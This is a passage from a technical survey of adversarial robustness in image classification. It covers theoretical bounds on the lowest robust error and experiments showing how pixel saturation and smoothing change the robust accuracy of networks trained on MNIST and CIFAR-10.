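Almost all of the Bayes classifier's robust error is avoidable here, whereas at least half is unavoidable in the Gaussian problem with the diagonal boundary. The Bayes classifier's robust error alone doesn't show whether a different classifier would help, as it does here, or only different data would, as in the Gaussian problem.

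### How far the best boundary moves

In the narrow-class example, a small movement of the boundary was enough. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, show that the movement is small quite generally as ε shrinks. They compare the region where an adversarial Bayes classifier outputs 1 with the corresponding region for the Bayes classifier, and measure the largest distance from a point in either region to the other region, within a bounded part of the space. This distance is at most

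C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners

Cε if the Bayes boundary is regular enough

For an l2 attacker, "regular enough" means that the boundary's normal direction changes at a limited rate. For an l-infinity attacker, the condition is different and allows some boundaries with flat sides and corners, such as a cube's.

The proof considers a robust region that extends a distance D into territory where the other label is more likely. Removing a ball of radius r from the protruding part corrects the output at points where the other label is more likely by a margin roughly proportional to D. It also creates new boundary, which adds robust error proportional to dε/r per unit volume. Near a boundary with corners, the ball can only be about as large as D. Removing it then lowers the robust error once D² exceeds some multiple of dε, so a region that protrudes that far is not optimal. A regular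 boundary leaves room for a ball of fixed size, which improves the limit on D from order √ε to order ε.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray had order ε^(1/(d+2)). With 3,072 coordinates and a budget of 8/255, that expression is 0.999, so it hardly depends on ε. The new exponents do not depend on the dimension, but the constants do, and for a regular boundary the constant is typically proportional to d. At 3,072 dimensions, the theorem therefore describes only extremely small budgets and gives no useful distance at 8/255.

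The theorem also requires conditions that fail when the Bayes error is zero and the boundary is hard. Both class densities must be continuous, their sum must be positive everywhere, and their difference must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. Continuity forces the two densities to be equal on the boundary, so an input there is equally likely to belong to either class. In the cube, one density drops from 1 to 0 at the boundary while the other jumps from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore does not cover the cube or the island.

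A small distance between the boundaries is also a poor guide to robust error. For two equally likely Gaussian classes with standard deviation 1 and means at −2 and 2, the Bayes threshold also minimizes robust error at a budget of 1.5. The distance is therefore zero, but the robust error is 31 percent, compared with a clean error of 2.3 percent. In the narrow-class example, moving the boundary by just over 0.03 cut the robust error from 51 percent to under 3 percent.

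Morris and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpart to results about restricted classifiers. Nakkiran had shown that for one problem, every linear classifier with a low clean error has a high robust error, and suggested that the fault lay in the simplicity of the classifiers and not in robustness as such. The theorem supports this view for the problems it covers, where a sufficiently flexible classifier can be optimal under attack while staying close to the Bayes classifier. (They describe the construction by Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers too, but its proof holds for every classifier.)

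### More than two classes

With three or more classes, pairs no longer determine the lowest robust error. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely classes, each a single point, at (0,1), (1,0) and (−1,0). The attacker can change a point's coordinates by at most 1 in total absolute value. The attacker can therefore move all three points to the origin, where any guess is right at most a third of the time, so the lowest robust error is 2/3.

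García Trillos and García Trillos use a formula that accounts for every group of classes that can meet at one point. It assigns each input x with label i a number g_i(x) of at most 1. Whenever the attacker can move inputs with different labels to a common point, their numbers must add up to at most 1. The largest possible average of these numbers is the best accuracy any classifier can have under attack. For the three points, the numbers add up to 1 and their average is 1/3.

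The number of groups grows quickly with the number of classes, so considering only pairs, or pairs and triples, saves work. Dropping constraints can only raise the estimate of the best accuracy, so the result is still a lower bound on robust error. In this example, the pair constraints alone allow each number to be 1/2, which gives a bound of 50 percent instead of the true 66.7 percent.

The formula covers classifiers that may output probabilities instead of a single label. Allowing probabilities doesn't lower the minimum robust error for two classes, but it can for three. Place three equally likely classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9, and let the attacker have an l2 budget of 1. The attacker can move any two corners to the same point, but not all three. A classifier that outputs a single label at each point can protect at most one corner, so its robust error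 is at least 2/3. A classifier that gives each of two classes probability 1/2 wherever their corners can be moved to the same point has an expected error of 1/2 under attack.

García Trillos and García Trillos extend the method to other losses, including cross-entropy, the multiclass logistic loss that most networks minimise in training. A learner can then compare a network's loss with the lowest loss any classifier could reach on the same images.

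### Estimating the lowest robust error from samples

These formulas need the full distribution, but for photographs only samples are available. The lowest robust error on a sample can be far below the true value. In the earlier sample of 50,000 points from the cube, labelled by the sum rule, no points pair at a budget of 8/255, so the estimate is zero, while the true value is about 43 percent or more. A fresh sample would almost certainly give zero again, so agreement between samples doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

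Kim and Kwon show another difficulty with a hard limit on the attacker. If the point (−1,0) in their example moves even slightly to the left, it can no longer reach the others, and the lowest robust error drops from 2/3 to 1/3. The quantity to be estimated can therefore jump when the data barely change.

To avoid such jumps, they replace the hard limit with a gradual cost, such as one proportional to the distance raised to a power greater than 1. Under their conditions, which include a unique solution to the underlying transport problem, the estimate from n samples is then approximately normally distributed around its own average, with fluctuations of order 1/√n. That average can still differ from the true value. In a second theorem, they remove this bias by adding random noise to the inputs, but the estimate is then of the optimum for the noisy inputs rather than the original ones.

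They also bound how much worse a classifier fitted to n samples is than the best one, under the gradual cost. In three or more dimensions, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/d). With d = 3072, halving the bound requires 2^3072 times as many samples. If the data occupy a set of much lower dimension, as photographs may, a smaller number replaces d. Morris and colleagues' guarantee for a regular boundary has a similar problem, since it requires somewhat more than ε^(−2d) samples, which exceeds 10^9000 for images of this size at the usual budget ε.

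Zhang and Sun (2024) derive a limit for images differently in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. The worst perturbation within the budget is at least as harmful as a random one, so any classifier's robust error is at least its error on randomly perturbed inputs. That error is at least the Bayes error of the perturbed distribution. In the threshold example at budget 0.1, uniform random shifts give a lower bound of 5 percent, well below the true minimum robust error of 20 percent.

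For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, their analysis gives an upper limit of 67.49 percent on certified robust accuracy, the share of images on which a proof guarantees the right answer under every permitted attack. The best certified result they cite is 62.84 percent. A limit that comes from the images should apply to every network, whether or not its robustness is proved. Yet the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison correctly classifies 75.28 percent of images under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times that budget. AutoAttack may miss some harmful perturbations, but it would have to miss them on almost 8 percent of images for the network's true robust accuracy to be as low as 67.49 percent. More likely, the analysis overestimates how much the image classes overlap, which is hard to estimate from samples in thousands of dimensions.

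## Experiments with networks retrained on rescaled images

Samples alone don't reveal the lowest possible robust error for photographs, but experimenters can transform a set of images, retrain a network on the result, and measure how its robust error changes. Ding and colleagues did this with MNIST and CIFAR-10, where networks differed far more in robustness than in accuracy on clean images. The best networks of the time had clean accuracies within three percentage points of each other on the two datasets. Under attack, adversarially trained networks correctly classified 89.3 percent of MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3, but only 45.8 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255, about a tenth of that budget.

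Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, while CIFAR-10 pixels spread over the whole range. Ding and colleagues therefore blurred the MNIST digits to make them more like photographs, and pushed the pixel values of the CIFAR-10 photographs towards the extremes.

### Smoothing and saturation

Smoothing compares each pixel with the average of an s × s window around it and keeps the brighter of the two:

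smoothed x = max( x, window average of x )

The strokes of a digit stay white and get a grey rim. For example, a black pixel beside a wide vertical stroke has three white pixels among the nine in its 3 × 3 window, so its value rises from 0 to 1/3.

Saturation acts on each pixel separately. At level p it is

T(x) = 1/2 + sign(2x − 1) |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2

Level 2 leaves the images unchanged. Higher levels move pixel values towards 0 or 1, lower levels move them towards mid-grey, and the infinite level rounds every pixel to black or white.

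At any finite level, saturation is strictly increasing in each pixel, so it is injective and leaves the Bayes error unchanged. Rounding to black and white maps different images to the same one, which can raise the Bayes error. Smoothing is reversible on purely black-and-white images, because white pixels stay at 1 and black pixels stay below 1. Ding and colleagues do not prove that smoothing is injective for digits that contain greys, and rely instead on a person still being able to read the smoothed digits.

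Two networks were trained on each version of the images, one on clean images and the other with PGD adversarial training, and both were tested on that version. The networks were LeNet5, a small network with two convolutional layers, for digits and WideResNet-28-4, which has 28 layers, for photographs. The test attack took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 on the digits, and 10 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 on the photographs. The training settings were the same for every version of a collection.

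### Steady clean accuracy, unsteady robust accuracy

The table gives results for the digits.

| MNIST version | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothed, window 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Smoothed, window 4 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 90.3% |
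| Smoothed, window 6 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 87.6% |
| Smoothed, window 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Standard training reaches 98.5 to 99.3 percent accuracy on every version of the images, but the adversarially trained network's robust error rises from 1.9 to 16.9 percent.

The effect is larger on the photographs. The right-hand column gives the share of test images on which PGD changed the network's own prediction. This share estimates the network's boundary mass.

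| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 66.4% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 56.4% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 31.3% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 6.2% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 1.6% |
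| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 0.9% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0.8% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0.8% |

With standard training, clean accuracy varies by little more than two points between levels 1 and 16, while robust accuracy rises from 33.0 to 79.4 percent. At level 16, mistakes on clean images account for 20.1 points of the network's 20.6 percent robust error, so the attack adds only 0.5 points.

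Beyond level 16, standard training also deteriorates. Ding and colleagues attribute this to lost information, but the rescaling is still injective at level 256, so it loses no information apart from rounding and leaves the Bayes error unchanged. At that level, every brightness above mid-grey is squeezed into the top 2 percent of the range, where the network evidently makes poor use of the differences. Trained networks can therefore have much higher error than the Bayes classifier even without an attack.

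### What saturation does to one pixel

Saturation is the power map applied to each pixel around mid-grey, with exponent 2/p. Its slope is

T′(x) = (2/p) |2x − 1|^(2/p − 1)

At level 16, this exceeds 1 only within about 12 brightness levels of mid-grey, and it falls to 1/8 at black and white. By the effective-budget rule, the attacker can change mid-grey pixels less than before, and dark and bright ones more. For example, a change of eight levels after saturation can raise an originally black pixel to about level 52 on the old scale. Robust accuracy nearly doubles even though most brightness values become easier to alter.

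The explanation probably lies in which side of mid-grey a pixel is on. The attacker can carry a pixel across only if its original value lies within

½ (2ε)^(p/2)

of mid-grey. At a budget of 8/255, that is 32 brightness levels for p = 1, eight for the original images, two for p = 3, half a level for p = 4 and 0.002 levels for p = 8. Pixels in an 8-bit image are never closer than half a level to mid-grey, which lies between 127 and 128. From level 8 upwards, then, the attacker cannot move a single pixel across.

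The network that standard training produced on the fully binarised photographs has a clean accuracy of 80.3 percent. If a step in front of it rounds every pixel to black or white, no permitted attack on photographs saturated to level 8 or more can change the network's input, so its robust accuracy on them is also 80.3 percent. The adversarially trained networks level off just below this figure, which suggests that they learned something close to rounding.

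Rounding also protects binarised digits at any perturbation budget below 0.5. It would give the standard network a robust accuracy of 98.5 percent, compared with 98.1 percent from adversarial training. This guarantees a robust error of 1.5 percent on the test digits without the linear programming that Ding and colleagues used to bound the effect of all permitted perturbations at once. Their certified network, trained on binarised digits with a budget raised gradually from 0.01 to 0.3, has a proven limit of 3.00 percent on robust error.

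### Exposure and edges

Experiments with gamma correction, a milder transformation, show why this matters for benchmarks. Gamma correction adjusts a photograph's exposure by replacing each pixel x with x^γ. It is injective, and a γ below 1 brightens the image. Ding and colleagues retrained networks on CIFAR-10 at five values of γ from 0.6 to 1.4. Clean accuracy was almost the same at every γ under standard training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely under adversarial training.

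The slope of the map is γx^(γ−1). For a dark pixel at 0.1, the slope is about 1.5 when γ = 0.6, so a budget of eight levels after the correction corresponds to about five levels before it. When γ = 1.4, the slope is about 0.56, and the same budget corresponds to about 14 levels. For bright pixels, the larger γ gives the larger slope. A training method tested on well-lit photographs may therefore do better or worse on darker photographs of the same scenes, even after retraining.

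Ding and colleagues also compared Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, with line drawings that an edge detector made from the same pictures.

| Images | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Edge version | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

Edge detection discards shading, so it is not injective, and standard training loses 4.4 points, but robust accuracy rises by 21.3 points. The clothing photographs and the line drawings are both harder than MNIST. The photographs are hard mainly under attack, while the drawings are hard mainly because they contain less information.

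### Volume, distance and training

Ding and colleagues tested several explanations for their results, including that saturation leaves the attacker less room to change an image. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can only get brighter, which halves its permitted range. These reductions multiply across 3,072 coordinates, so the permitted region around a fully binarised photograph has a volume about 2^2988 times smaller than the region around an original photograph.

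Letting the attacker leave the range from 0 to 1 made almost no difference, though it should have removed most of the advantage of saturated images if this explanation were right. Robust accuracy at level 16 stayed at 79.4 percent, and on the fully binarised photographs it fell from 79.7 to 79.4 percent. The largest drop was two points, on binarised digits, so they rejected the explanation.

Distance between classes was a better predictor of robust accuracy, which was generally higher when the distances were larger. For each image, they averaged the l2 distances to the nearest tenth of the images in other classes, then averaged the smallest tenth of these values within each class. They avoided l-infinity distances because two images almost always differ by nearly 1 in some pixel. To test whether distance alone was enough to explain robust accuracy, they shrank the original and binarised digits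 towards mid-grey until their distances matched those of smoothed digits.

| Inter-class distance | Smoothed digits | Original digits, scaled | Binarised digits, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% (window 3) | 94.6% (factor 0.970) | 98.6% (factor 0.821) |
| 7.01 | 90.3% (window 4) | 95.5% (factor 0.955) | 98.6% (factor 0.809) |
| 6.85 | 89.6% (window 5) | 94.9% (factor 0.932) | 98.5% (factor 0.790) |

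Robust accuracy differs by up to nine points within a row, so distance alone does not determine it. Rounding may also explain this difference. At a factor of 0.790, black becomes 0.105, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise it only to 0.405, which still rounds to black. The same attacker can raise a pixel at 1/3, on the grey rim of a smoothed digit, to 0.63, which rounds to white. Two collections can therefore have the same average distance between classes but differ in how many pixels the attacker can push past 0.5.

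On the original digits, widening the network from an eighth of the usual width to the usual width raised robust accuracy from 87.1 percent to 95.1 percent, but widening it further brought no improvement. The CIFAR-10 experiments used networks of three widths.

| Width factor | Robust accuracy, original training images | Robust accuracy, original test images | Robust accuracy, test images at level 16 |
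|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32.4% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 50.4% | 45.5% | 75.5% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 43.2% | 79.4% |

Saturation helps networks of every width tested. The widest network resists attack on 90.3 percent of the photographs it trained on but only 43.2 percent of new ones, so it has enough capacity to fit the training images robustly but generalises poorly from them. Robust accuracy on test photographs was still rising when the researchers used all 50,000 training images, whereas on digits it levelled off at about 27,000.

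### How much PGD overstates robust accuracy

The 2019 robust accuracies are upper bounds because PGD can miss harmful perturbations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

How much PGD overstates robust accuracy depends on how the network was trained. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate the overstatement at about one percentage point for a 40-step PGD attack on networks like theirs. For a faster training method, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports robust accuracy of 51.31 percent under 50-step PGD and 42.43 percent under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 45.8 percent under 20-step PGD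 and is listed at 44.04 percent on RobustBench.

The 10-step attack on saturated photographs therefore probably gave figures that are somewhat too high. An overstatement of nine points would not account for a rise of 36, but the overstatement could grow with saturation, because PGD follows the slope of the loss and a network that nearly rounds its input has almost no slope to follow. The guarantee for the rounding classifier does not rely on any attack, so about 80 percent is achievable on heavily saturated photographs, whatever the true figures for the 2019 networks are.

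### Robust accuracy since 2019

In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 93.68 percent and a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent (a robust error of 26.29 percent). The network with the lowest robust error in Bunzel's list, 24.72 percent under AutoAttack, ranked second because a stronger attack raised its robust error to 26.90 percent.

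These networks classify unaltered photographs, on which the 2019 network scored 43.2 percent. If the AutoAttack figures are close to the truth, better training has gained about 30 points without changing the test images, while saturation gained 36 points in 2019. In that case, most of the 36-point difference was not due to a limit that the original photographs impose on every classifier. We still don't know how far apart the best possible robust accuracies on original and saturated photographs are, since better training might help on saturated photographs too.

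Robust networks also lose less clean accuracy than they used to. In 2019, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 95.0 to 85.4 percent. Bunzel compares recent robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds a loss of 4.8 to 7.8 points.

Much of the progress came from more data and computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images. They also trained many smaller networks and fitted a formula that predicts performance from network size, number of images and image quality. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent no matter how large the training run is, and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

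In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated human accuracy at about 90 percent. In roughly a tenth of the images, the original label no longer matched what people saw. The usual assumption that a change of eight brightness levels preserves the true label is therefore only approximately right for CIFAR-10, at least when the attack targets a robust network. Human robust error could be higher than 10 percent, because the attack looked for changes that fool the network, and changes chosen to fool people might do more damage.

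### Where trained networks place their boundaries

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far photographs lie from the decision boundaries of trained networks. They used two architectures, each with both ordinary and adversarial training, and 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. For every image, they searched for the shortest l2 perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distances are upper bounds because the search can miss a closer boundary.

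Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images and makes it flatter. The table gives the accuracy of one pair of networks when each image is moved a given distance toward the closest boundary point found.

| l2 length of perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
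| 1 | 0% | 36.3% |

The typical image lies little more than 0.1 from the decision boundary after ordinary training, and between 0.5 and 1 from it after adversarial training. The images and their labels are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the training.

The ordinary network is also vulnerable in directions other than the closest one. Even in the tenth direction, a perturbation of length 0.25 reduces its accuracy to 10.5 percent, while the adversarially trained network stays at 90.8 percent. Sampling between the directions showed that the distance to the boundary grows slowly and smoothly. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary is close to an image in a large range of directions, which contradicts the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets.

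They measured curvature only for the smaller architecture, on 50 images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary near the images and between pairs of test images. The training method affected distance and curvature more than the architecture or clean accuracy did.

### A robust classifier that is hard to learn

A robust classifier may exist even when no learner can find it with a realistic amount of data. Prach and Lampert (2024) prove this in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* by constructing an example. The first d − 1 coordinates of an input are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. An arbitrary rule φ assigns a label of −1 or 1 to every combination of them. The last coordinate is δφ, a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

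An accurate classifier is easy to learn because the sign of the last coordinate gives the label. An attacker with an l2 budget of δ can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier must use the others. Rounding each of the first d − 1 coordinates to −1 or 1 and applying φ gives a robust error of zero. But the learner has to learn φ from examples, and each example reveals its value for only one combination of rounded coordinates. With 50,000 examples and d = 23, the learner sees at most 1.2 percent of the 4.2 million combinations and can only guess the rest, so its robust error, averaged over all possible choices of φ, is at least 49 percent.

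CIFAR-10 has a weaker form of this property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the photographs vary most, leaving about 2 percent of the variance. A standard network trained on what remained still reached about 85 percent accuracy. Ordinary training can therefore rely on patterns so faint that a small perturbation erases them. Prach and Lampert also trained networks whose output can never change by more than their input does, which makes robustness easy to prove. These networks could fit the training photographs robustly with almost no error but did much worse on new ones. Doubling the number of training photographs raised the proven robust accuracy by about five points at an l2 budget of 36/255.

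In the constructed problem, dividing the last coordinate by δ, an injective change of scale, turns it into −1 or 1. Its sign then gives a classifier that is accurate, easy to learn and robust to any perturbation with l2 norm below 1. The lowest possible robust error is zero both before and after the change, but the robust error a learner can expect falls from about one half to zero. Saturation may likewise have helped the 2019 networks partly by making robust patterns easier to learn from 50,000 photographs.
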